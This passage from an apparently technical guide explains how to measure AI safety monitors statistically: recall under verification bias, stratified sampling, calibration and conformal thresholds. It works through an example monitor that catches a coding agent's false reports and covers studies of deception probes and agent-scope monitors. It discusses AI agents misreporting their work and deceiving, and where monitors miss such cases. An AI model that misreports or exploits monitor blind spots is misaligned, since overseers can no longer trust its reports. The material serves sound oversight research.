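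Rereading does not help when the labels follow a definition that differs from the target. Tehabsim and colleagues manually audited the labels in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks for attacks that try to make models produce harmful content, and found that the labels did not reliably track harm that anyone could act on. They kept these analyses out of their main results and interpreted their true-positive rates as the share of attack prompts detected, without claiming to measure how many harmful outputs were prevented.

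## Drawing the labelled sample

If an engineer needs ten minutes to compare a report with its log, labelling the company's whole month of reports would take nearly 17,000 hours. Suppose the company has about three weeks of one engineer's time, enough for 700 labels, to estimate its monitor's recall, and the true recall is 60%.

It could draw the 700 at random from all 100,000 transcripts. Such a sample mirrors the traffic, but at a base rate of 0.5% it would contain only three or four false reports on average, and about 3% of such samples would contain none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that in large random samples the variance of estimated recall is approximately

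R(1 − R) / (nπ)

where R is the true recall, n the number of labels and π the base rate. The product nπ is the number of real cases the sample should contain, and the many harmless ones add nothing. To estimate a recall of 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 18,400 labels.

Labelling only flagged transcripts turns up far more false reports than labelling a random sample of the same size, and the company's reviewers read many of the flagged transcripts anyway. These labels are enough to measure precision but not recall, because of the selective labels problem. Every false report in the labelled sample would be one the monitor had flagged, so apparent recall would be 100% however many it missed.

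A third plan is to sample the flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates. Suppose the engineer labels 200 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts and finds 60 false reports, then labels 500 of the 99,000 unflagged ones and finds one false report.

### Verification bias

The engineer read one in five flagged transcripts but only one in 198 of the others, which inflates the monitor's apparent recall. The monitor had flagged 60 of the 61 false reports the engineer found, or 98%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when patients who screen positive are more likely to have the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, than those who screen negative.

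To correct it, the company can weight each labelled transcript by the inverse of its probability of selection. If a group h has Nₕ transcripts and the engineer labels nₕ of them at random, each one counts as

wₕ = Nₕ / nₕ

transcripts.

| | Labelled | False reports found | Weight | Estimated false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 1 | 198 | 198 |

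Weighted recall is 300/498, or about 60%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the equivalent correction for medical tests in 1983. Let M be 1 if the monitor flags a transcript, Y be 1 if the report is false, and L be 1 if the engineer labels it. Bayes' theorem gives recall in terms of P(Y = 1 | M), the rate of false reports among flagged or unflagged transcripts. The company knows this rate only for labelled transcripts. If the choice of what to label depended on nothing but M, the rate is the same for the unlabelled ones, and

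recall = P(M=1) · P(Y=1 | M=1, L=1) / Σₘ P(M=m) · P(Y=1 | M=m, L=1)

For the company this is 0.01 × 0.30 / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.002), which is again 60%.

The raw odds of recall (cases caught to cases missed) equal the estimated true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two labelling rates. Here that ratio is 39.6, which turns odds of 300 to 198 into 60 to 1. The same imbalance makes the false-positive rate look worse than it is. The raw labels contain 140 false alarms among 639 accurate reports, or 22%, while the weighted figure is 0.70%. Precision needs no correction because it concerns only flagged transcripts, but *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this holds only if the test result alone determines who gets verified. If the engineer picked flagged sessions that users had complained about, precision would be biased too.

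Verification bias was common in medicine long after Begg and Greenes described it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals, 54% of which had it. Even a careful study can verify too few negative results to correct for the bias reliably. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate-cancer trial in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had detected a lesion. The trial's only evidence about cancers that all three tests missed therefore came from one man who was not chosen at random. Day and colleagues recommend examining a random share of those who test negative. They also extend the correction to several tests by treating each combination of results as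 its own group, which a company with three monitors could do with eight groups.

The weights are exact when the company sets the sampling rates itself. If it instead inherited labels from a review queue whose selection rules nobody recorded, it has to estimate the weights from features such as session length. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), who describe the *proxymate* framework that Meta uses to check proxy measurements, warn that estimated weights can vary wildly when the labelled cases differ greatly from the traffic. In severe cases they recommend collecting new labels or making a claim about a narrower population. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no labels.

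Some researchers avoid weights by keeping real cases at their natural frequency. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors that check a hacking agent's commands before they run, left violations at 7.7% of tool calls so that precision would stay realistic. That works at 7.7%, but at the company's 0.5% it again means labelling a large random sample. Using an enriched sample without weights overstates precision, as a balanced test set does. In one test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs were failures and precision was 0.97 to 0.99. If error rates stayed the same, a precision of 0.98 on that sample would drop to about 0.035 at the company's base rate.

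### How little one missed case establishes

The weighted estimate of 60% happens to be right, but it depends on a single transcript. If the engineer had found none, the estimate would have been 100%, and if she had found two, it would have been 43%.

An exact 95% interval makes this uncertainty explicit. Its upper end is the rate p at which finding one case or fewer in 500 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

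(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ + 500p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is p = 1.11%, which is the upper end of the range. The lower end is 0.0051%, the rate at which the probability of finding at least one false report would be 2.5%. Multiplied by 99,000, these rates give between about 5 and 1,100 missed false reports. If we take the 300 caught as known, recall is between about 21% and 98%. Labelling the other 800 flagged transcripts would confirm the 300 but would not change this range.

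Only more labels from the unflagged group can narrow it. The table assumes that the engineer keeps finding one false report per 500.

| Unflagged transcripts labelled | False reports found | Missed cases (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5 to 1,098 | 21% to 98% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 64 to 461 | 39% to 82% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 95 to 364 | 45% to 76% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 121 to 306 | 50% to 71% |

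The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed cases the sample contains. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many random labels are needed to estimate a rare rate to within 20% of its value. They need 865 labels for a rate of 10%, 9,508 for 1% and 95,941 for 0.1%. On average, these samples would contain about 86, 95 and 96 positives respectively. By the same formula, the company's rate of 200 in 99,000 would need about 47,000 labels, or 32,000 after correcting for the large share of the pool being sampled.

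Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same fragility in medicine. They simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease, 10% had the definitive examination, and the test's true AUROC was 0.75. After correction for verification bias, the estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

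They also warn against using the bootstrap here, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. If those data contain no missed case, no resample will contain one either. In their simulations, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. One published study of a test for cervical cancer had reported a corrected sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 100% after finding no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

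When the engineer finds nothing, a simple calculation still gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no cases in n independent labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so for small p

p ≈ 3/n

When a sample of n transcripts contains no false reports, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3/n on the rate. If the engineer had found none in 500 unflagged transcripts, the rate could still have been as high as 0.6%, or 594 missed cases among all the unflagged transcripts. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3.

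The rule also gives the number of harmless cases needed to establish a very low false-positive rate. A monitor that raises no alarms on 300 harmless cases may still have a false-positive rate of 1%. The company would need a rate of about 0.03% to reach 90% precision, and to support that claim it would have to test the monitor on about 9,000 harmless cases without a single alarm.

Measuring the false-positive rate in live traffic takes far fewer labels. The company already knows that the monitor raised 1,000 flags and that nearly all of its transcripts are harmless, so it only has to estimate what share of the flags are wrong. Based on the 200 labels, that share is between about 63% and 76%, so the false-positive rate is between about 0.63% and 0.77%.

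### Sampling by score

If missed cases tend to score just below the threshold, the engineer can find more of them by looking there. In stratified sampling, the company divides the transcripts into score bands, labels a random sample in each, and combines the results using the weights Nₕ/nₕ. The estimated rate over all N transcripts is

p̂ = Σₕ (Nₕ/N) · p̂ₕ

where p̂ₕ is the rate found in band h. For a total of n labels, the division that minimises the variance of p̂ is

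nₕ = n · Nₕσₕ / Σₖ Nₖσₖ, with σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

A band gets more labels if it is large or if its cases are a mix of positives and negatives. The true rates pₕ are unknown, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each band. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot, because a band with no positives in its pilot would otherwise get no further labels.

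One test of the method used 1.7 million news-site comments already labelled for toxicity. A simple keyword filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. Estimating that 4.1% to within 20% of its value took labels on 2,247 randomly chosen comments. Using a classifier to divide the comments into eight bands of equal size, with pilot samples of 50, reduced this to about 940. On six Reddit forums, where the classifier was applied to unfamiliar text, the reduction was smaller, between 15% and 42%.

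Suppose that 160 of the company's 200 missed false reports are among the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, and the other 40 are scattered over the remaining 95,000. If the company divided its labels between these two groups in the best way, it could estimate the number of missed cases as precisely as before with 62% fewer labels. But about 71% of the labels it still needed would go to the lower-scoring group, where the engineer would find almost no missed cases.

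The lower band needs to be sampled too. If the engineer labelled 500 transcripts in each band, she would expect to find 20 false reports in the upper one, each with a weight of 8, for an estimated total of 160. She would most likely find none in the lower band, but by the rule of three it could still hold as many as 570. Recall could then be as low as 29%, even if the estimate of 160 were exact. Sampling by score therefore helps most with near misses and least with false reports that the monitor confidently scores low.

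One remedy is to define the bands with a different model. Wei and colleagues used a trained language model to sort the comments that the keyword filter had passed, and the company could use a judge model to sort the transcripts that an activation probe had passed. A poor sorting model can't bias the estimate, because people still assign the labels and the weights are still known, but it can waste labels. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) found that stratification cut the variance of estimated accuracy by more than 65% in some cases, but that badly chosen groups could increase it.

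When a sample is drawn mainly from high scores, the few low-scoring items in it need large weights. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, does not weight its score bands, partly because the lowest band's weight would be extremely large. An unweighted sample can still be used to compare classifiers on the same images, but it does not give recall in the traffic. If the company ignored the weight of 198, it would get a recall of 98%.

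Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive importance sampling gives each case its own probability of selection and updates these probabilities as labels come in. It weights each drawn case by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability with which the case was drawn and p(x) is its probability under random sampling. On one dataset with 1,075 negatives for every positive, random and stratified sampling both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured informative cases. Stratified sampling did badly because, in this test, it gave each band labels in proportion to its size and so found few extra positives. The simpler methods were competitive on datasets where the classes were closer to balance.

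The company could guard against blind spots by drawing a fixed share δ of the labels at random from all traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 1/δ. Those random labels would also be useful for other estimates, including later rechecks. There are fewer options at very small labelling budgets, because many existing techniques assume hundreds or thousands of labels from the start (*Low-Shot Validation*, 2021).

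### Transcripts that resemble each other

All these intervals assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the 500 unflagged transcripts come from 50 users, ten from each. A user whose test suite always crashes might account for several false reports, and a user with simple tasks for none. If ρ is the correlation between the labels of two transcripts from the same user, and each user contributes m transcripts, the effective sample size is

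n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3, the 500 labels are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and finding no false reports would put an upper bound of 2.2% on the false-report rate instead of 0.6%. If all of a user's transcripts had the same label, the 500 would be equivalent to only 50. The same applies to transcripts that share a scenario or a prompt template, and synthetic test sets often contain hundreds of variations on a few templates.

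*ScopeJudge* has 4,897 labelled tool calls with roughly 380 violations, which it describes as enough for stable estimates of recall. But the calls come from only 100 agent runs, averaging 49 each. If the correlation between calls in the same run (ρ) were 0.1, they would give about as much information as 840 independent calls. An agent that has misunderstood which machines it may attack will probably break the rule several times in a row, so the 380 violations may come from far fewer separate mistakes.

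Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. Darmon and colleagues check this with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 510 for the company's 700 labels. The formula doesn't account for how rare the target is, though, and the estimate of recall still depends on one missed case despite the seemingly adequate effective sample size.

More transcripts from the same users add little information, so the company should spread its labels over as many users as possible. To compute a confidence interval, it can resample whole users instead of single transcripts. Gao similarly resampled whole requests when comparing two monitors of AI agents. At a 5% limit on false positives, a monitor with access to activations caught 8.3 percentage points more attacks than one without, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 11.7.

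### Separate data for training, thresholds and testing

The company needs labels to fit its monitor's weights, set its threshold and measure its performance, and it can't safely use the same labels for all three. Suppose it builds 20 versions of the monitor, each with a true recall of 60%, and tests them all on the same 60 false reports. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 72% on average, by luck. The company can use these reports to choose a version or a threshold, but it then needs fresh cases to find out how good its choice is.

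The split should keep related transcripts together. If one user's sessions appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by recognising the user's codebase. Gao checked for this kind of overlap with 762 test requests that were absent from the training data. The monitor with activations kept its advantage on these requests, so overlap had not produced that advantage. However, the monitor caught only 71% of attacks at the 5% limit, below the 80% Gao had required in advance.

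A single split can also give a good result by luck. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the labelled reference examples that their detectors depend on. On the language model Mistral, detection of one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws, while the overall AUROC barely changed. Their original draws were flattering, ranking first by AUROC on three models and second of 50 on the fourth. Repeating the split many times and reporting the spread for each type of case would show how much the results depend on the draw.

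How to divide a limited labelling budget depends on what the company wants to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses results on a few small models to predict how many training labels a probe needs, which could free labels for testing. To correct a rate estimated by a judge model, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start with a pilot of about ten cases of each true class and use the judge's error rates to divide the remaining test labels. With the company's figures, their variance formula would give about 34 harmless cases for every real one, because a small error in the false-positive rate applies to 99,500 transcripts. Testing recall requires real cases instead, so a sample designed for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

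## Turning the score into a probability or an alarm threshold

Suppose the company's probe gives a transcript a score of 0.9. An engineer deciding whether to read it wants to know how likely the report is to be false. Whoever sets the alarm wants to know how often harmless transcripts score that high. A calibration set can answer both questions. The company can turn scores into probabilities by fitting a function to labelled examples of both false reports and harmless transcripts. It needs only the harmless transcripts to set a threshold, which can keep false alarms within the chosen limit even if the scores can't be read as probabilities.

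### Three maps from scores to probabilities

Platt scaling replaces the logistic function that turns a probe's raw output z into its score s with one fitted to the calibration set:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The company chooses the slope a and the intercept b that make the observed labels most probable. Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. If a judge model reports only s, the company can compute z = ln(s/(1 − s)) after moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inside the range.

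Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the probabilities pᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², subject to pᵢ ≤ pⱼ whenever sᵢ < sⱼ

where yᵢ is 1 for a false report and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm, which *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) calls pair-adjacent violators, averages neighbours that are out of order. Suppose five transcripts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the reports at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 are false. The labels in order are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so each becomes 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method has now declared every score of 0.7 or more a certain false report, on the evidence of two transcripts.

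Isotonic regression usually needs more data than Platt scaling because it is more flexible. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared the two on eight problems, using boosted-tree classifiers and calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling gave the lower squared error with fewer than about 2,000 cases. That figure isn't a general rule, since isotonic regression worked better in *Low-Shot Validation*, which had only tens of labels and very rare positives. A company with enough labels can hold some back and compare both maps on them. Either map, like a threshold, needs labels that weren't used to train the probe, as *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) advises.

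Each map has a different weakness. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so it can't correct a probe whose probabilities are all too high. Platt scaling fits poorly if the true curve isn't logistic. If the company feeds it s instead of z, it distorts even a perfectly calibrated score, a problem that *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) analyses. Isotonic regression can overfit to a single label. In the company's weighted sample, the one false report found among the unflagged transcripts counts as 198, so it would raise the fitted probability around whatever score it had.

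Platt scaling and isotonic regression both assume that the true rate rises with the score. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) notes that this assumption may not hold. Suppose the highest scores go to transcripts in which the agent is honestly editing a file about fraud, so the true rate dips at the top of the score range. Isotonic regression would flatten the dip into a plateau, and Platt scaling would fit a smoothly rising curve through it.

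### Why a better probability is not a better ranking

A strictly increasing map can change the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. Any threshold on the new scale flags the same transcripts as some threshold on the old one. Isotonic regression can't put the transcripts in a better order either, although it may give the same value to some that had different scores.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) show that these maps can do little for a coarse score. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed those values, but the threshold still fell between the same two neighbours. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, Claude's actual rate was 4.0%, whether or not either map was applied.

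Improving the ranking takes new information, which can come from scoring each item more than once. When Bista and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaged three runs per email, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and recall at a false-positive rate of about 0.5% rose from 29% to 73%. New information can also come from a feature that isn't part of the score, such as session length. If high scores mean less in long sessions, the company can fit one map for short sessions and another for long ones. Each map keeps the order within its own group, but long sessions move down the combined list. The drawback is that each map is fitted on fewer labels.

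### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram groups cases into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed share of positives in each bin against the mean prediction. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the monitor's probabilities are too low, and points below it mean that they are too high. If the labelled sample over-represents some scores, the observed shares must be calculated using the sampling weights.

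The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k holds nₖ of N cases, with mean prediction p̄ₖ and observed share ȳₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

When all the cases in a bin have the same prediction, it splits exactly into three parts:

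BS = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first part, called reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how informative the forecast is by how far each bin's observed rate is from the overall rate ȳ. The third, uncertainty, depends only on ȳ. In the company's month it is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.00498.

Suppose the monitor outputs only two probabilities, one for flagged transcripts and one for the rest, and that 30% of flagged transcripts and 0.2% of the rest contain false reports.

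| Forecast | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for every transcript | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00498 |
| 30% if flagged, 0.2% if not | 0 | 0 | 0.00088 | 0.00410 |
| 90% if flagged, 0.2% if not | 0.006 | 0.00360 | 0.00088 | 0.00770 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE but is useless. The overconfident forecast gives a probability three times too high for flagged transcripts, yet its ECE is only 0.6 percentage points because 99% of the weight is on transcripts nobody would read. It ranks transcripts as well as the calibrated forecast does, but its Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's. When the target is rare, the company should report calibration separately for the high scores on which it acts. It should also compare the monitor's Brier score with that of a constant forecast, because a monitor that always answered zero could achieve a seemingly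 excellent score of 0.005.

Small bins also make a monitor look less calibrated than it is. If a bin holds 20 transcripts and the true rate is 30%, the observed share has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Since ECE adds up absolute differences, these chance errors don't cancel, so even a perfectly calibrated monitor will have an ECE above zero.

### Correcting for the base rate

A probability fitted on one mixture of cases is wrong for another. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a report is false equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among false reports than among accurate ones. If the calibration set has base rate π₀ and the traffic has base rate π₁, then

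odds in traffic = odds in calibration set × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose a score corresponds to a 90% probability on a calibration set with equal numbers of false and accurate reports. The base-rate odds there are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the company's month the base-rate odds are 1 to 199. The new odds are 9/199, so the probability is 9/208, or about 4.3%.

The correction subtracts the same constant, here ln 199 or about 5.3, from the log-odds of every case. This changes only the intercept, which is enough to correct a logistic model trained on undersampled negatives, as *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* also notes. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't make this correction. If a company has already weighted its labels to match the traffic, applying the correction would count the base rate twice.

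The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. Probabilities of 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% on the balanced set become 33%, 50% and 83% in the company's traffic. Distinguishing between those balanced-set probabilities requires many labelled cases with very high scores, including enough harmless ones to measure how rare harmless cases are at those scores.

The formula also assumes that the calibration set and traffic differ only in their proportions of false and accurate reports. Scores within each group must have the same distribution in the calibration set as in traffic. If the harmless transcripts in the calibration set are all easy ones, the likelihood ratio of 9 is too high, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct it.

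### A threshold for a false-alarm budget

If the company will tolerate false alarms on a share α of harmless transcripts, it can score n harmless calibration transcripts and set the threshold at the r-th highest score, where r is α(n + 1) rounded down. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. With 2,000 transcripts and α at 1%, the threshold is the 20th highest score.

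The threshold depends on which transcripts happened to be in the set. If they are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. The mean of this distribution is r/(n + 1), just under 1% here, but the rate for a particular set can be far from the mean when n is small.

| Harmless calibration cases | Threshold | True false-positive rate (middle 95%) |
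|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 500 | 5th highest | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 20th highest | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 500 cases, the company could therefore get from about 320 to 2,000 false alarms a month on a budget of 1%. Bista and colleagues found similar variation when they drew calibration sets of different sizes for a small classifier trained on their emails. The standard deviation of the false-positive rate was 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

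Conformal prediction is a family of methods that gives this rule a guarantee for any sample size. For a new transcript with score s, it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. This p-value isn't the probability that the report is accurate. A value of 0.01 means only that a harmless transcript would have at most a 1% chance of one so low.

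The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the new harmless transcript and the n calibration transcripts are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so its chance of being among the top r is r/(n + 1), which is at most α. The scores can have any distribution, and ties can only lower the false-alarm rate. But with a 1% budget and fewer than 99 harmless cases, p cannot get as low as 0.01, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. The company's much tighter budget of 33 false alarms a month would need about 3,000 cases.

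The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the company will have only one. Gao uses a stricter rule that keeps the true rate within budget with 95% confidence. It chooses the largest r for which the 95th percentile of the beta distribution is at most α. With 2,000 cases and a 1% budget, the threshold moves from the 20th highest score to the 13th. The smallest usable set has ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) cases, rounded up, which is 59 for a 5% budget and about 9,000 for the company's budget. This rule needs independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. One of Gao's tests, on agents working in a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% budget. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 but raised no alarms, so its false-positive rate of zero wasn't evidence that it worked well.

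Both rules fail if the calibration transcripts differ from the traffic, for example because the company also used them to train the probe, or because its users have changed since. Bista and colleagues show that if the two distributions of harmless cases differ by a total variation distance ε (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event), the false-positive rate can rise to at most α + ε. With a false-positive budget of 0.033%, an ε of 0.1% could quadruple the false alarms.

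### Ties and units

When scores are coarse, many calibration cases share the threshold value, and the monitor has to flag all of them or none. This may explain why Claude's false-positive rate in Bista and colleagues' test was four times the 1% target. If the true rate at that threshold was 4%, Claude should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails used to set the threshold, but the target allowed only 17. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile and also flagging scores equal to it could produce the gap.

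The conformal threshold lowered Claude's false-positive rate to 0.8% and its recall from 94% to 88%. No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false-positive rate close to the target, so its rate dropped to 0.1% and its recall to 56%. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o as a scorer when the false-positive limit is 1%.

The threshold must also be calibrated on the same unit as the budget. Suppose the monitor scores each of 20 steps in a transcript, with a 1% false-positive rate per step, and any alarm sends the whole transcript to a reviewer. If the errors are independent, a harmless transcript has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of raising an alarm. Otherwise, the chance can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Calibrating on the highest score in each harmless transcript solves this. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this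 for probes on models that control robots, using the highest score in each successful episode. The sample size n is then the number of transcripts, not steps.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and drew calibration curves for six other datasets labelled by GPT-4o. Most curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes usually underestimated the stakes relative to those labels. Most language-model monitors they tested were poorly calibrated too.

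These curves describe test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes. Suppose that 70% of the conversations scored 0.5 in such a set are high-stakes. If high-stakes conversations made up 1% of real traffic, the base-rate correction would reduce the 70% to 2.3%, and a score of 0.5 would greatly overestimate the probability that a conversation is high-stakes. The team also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 out of 10 or was unsure about, so the curves don't cover the ambiguous cases in which a probability would be most useful.

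Calibration was worst on two of the datasets, probably for different reasons. The MTS Dialog test set has only 86 doctor-patient conversations, so ten equal bins would hold about nine each, and chance could easily move a bin by 17 percentage points. The Mental Health set has 540, so noise is a weaker explanation. The probes were also worse at ranking those conversations than nearly all the other monitors. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the probes never properly learned what high stakes means in that dataset, but say they do not know why. Refitting the map from scores to probabilities could correct the average there but not the ranking.

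Training a probe further on labelled data from the setting where it will be used can improve its ranking. For the four datasets with spare labelled data, the team started with probes trained on synthetic conversations and trained them further on a few real ones. Thirty-two real conversations raised the mean AUROC noticeably, and with more, the probes scored higher than the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real conversations were available.

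Half the examples in each small training set were high-stakes, and a balanced set like this is harder to collect when the target is rare. The coding company would have to label about 3,200 random transcripts to find 16 false reports. It could find 16 by labeling 53 flagged transcripts instead, but those would mostly train the probe on cases it already catches.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best language model had 55% recall and the best probe had 43%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. On the same data, Gao's monitor, which combined a probe with features of the text, had an AUROC of 0.957. Gao had only 69 independent harmless cases for calibration, so the stricter rule set the threshold for a 5% false-positive budget at the highest score among them. At that threshold, the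 monitor had 64% recall and raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless test cases. More calibration cases might have justified a lower threshold and raised recall.

McKenzie and colleagues propose using probes as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then reads the k% whose scores are closest to the median. The system averages the two scores where both exist and otherwise keeps the probe's score. With a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, the cascade did as well when the model read 40% of the conversations as when it read all of them. Because the second score adds information, combining the two can improve the ranking as well as save money. But averaging makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales, which is a reason to map both to probabilities first. One cascade, which used a small prompted model, did much worse than the probe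 alone.

Choosing cases near the median suits a balanced test set, where the boundary between high and low stakes is probably in the middle. At a base rate of 0.5%, the median transcript is almost certainly harmless, so the judge would review cases that were never in doubt. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection rule for deployment.

The coding company would do better to send the judge its highest-scoring transcripts. Suppose the top 5,000 contain 460 of the 500 false reports. If the judge recognised 80% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 4,540, the cascade would catch 368 false reports and raise 45 false alarms. Recall would be 74% and precision 89%, compared with 60% and 30% for the probe alone. These figures assume that the judge isn't misled by the same transcripts as the probe. The cascade would miss the 40 false reports outside the top 5,000 however good the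 judge is.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the original Apollo probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They reported that the probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 across their datasets, and that it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when they set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

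Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the method and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper and its released code. To get a 1% false-positive rate, the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. But the probe's score for a response is the mean of its token scores, so the threshold should have been the 99th percentile of those means. With the correct threshold, recall on the dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

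Pooling tokens gives long responses more weight, which may explain why the error raised recall. This weighting can lower the threshold even though single tokens vary more than averages do, which would normally raise the 99th percentile. Suppose 970 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 0.1, and another 30 have ten tokens each, all scoring 1. The short responses supply only 0.15% of the tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is below 0.1. All 30 exceed it, and the false-positive rate is 3%. The correct threshold would be 1, and none of them would exceed it. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether short responses caused the difference in Apollo's data. But recall fell after the correction, so the original threshold must have been too low, and the probe was probably flagging more than 1% of harmless responses.

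The error does not affect the published AUROCs. The 73.2% comes from one dataset, so it does not replace the whole published range. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could alter recall considerably. To catch this kind of mistake, developers can run the finished monitor on harmless responses not used to set the threshold and count how many whole responses raise an alarm. A 1% threshold should flag about ten out of 1,000, and a count of 30 would clearly indicate an error.

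## Testing what the signal responds to

A monitor can rank transcripts well and keep to its false-alarm budget while responding to something that only accompanies the target. Suppose the coding company's agents word their false reports more confidently than their accurate ones. A probe trained on those reports could learn to detect confident wording, and it would still pass tests on held-out reports from the same agents. Confident wording is then a confound, a feature that occurs with the target in the labelled data but isn't part of it. Style, format, length and topic are common confounds. To check for one, the company can measure how well the suspected feature alone predicts the labels, or collect cases where either the feature or the target is present without the other.

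### What simple text features can predict

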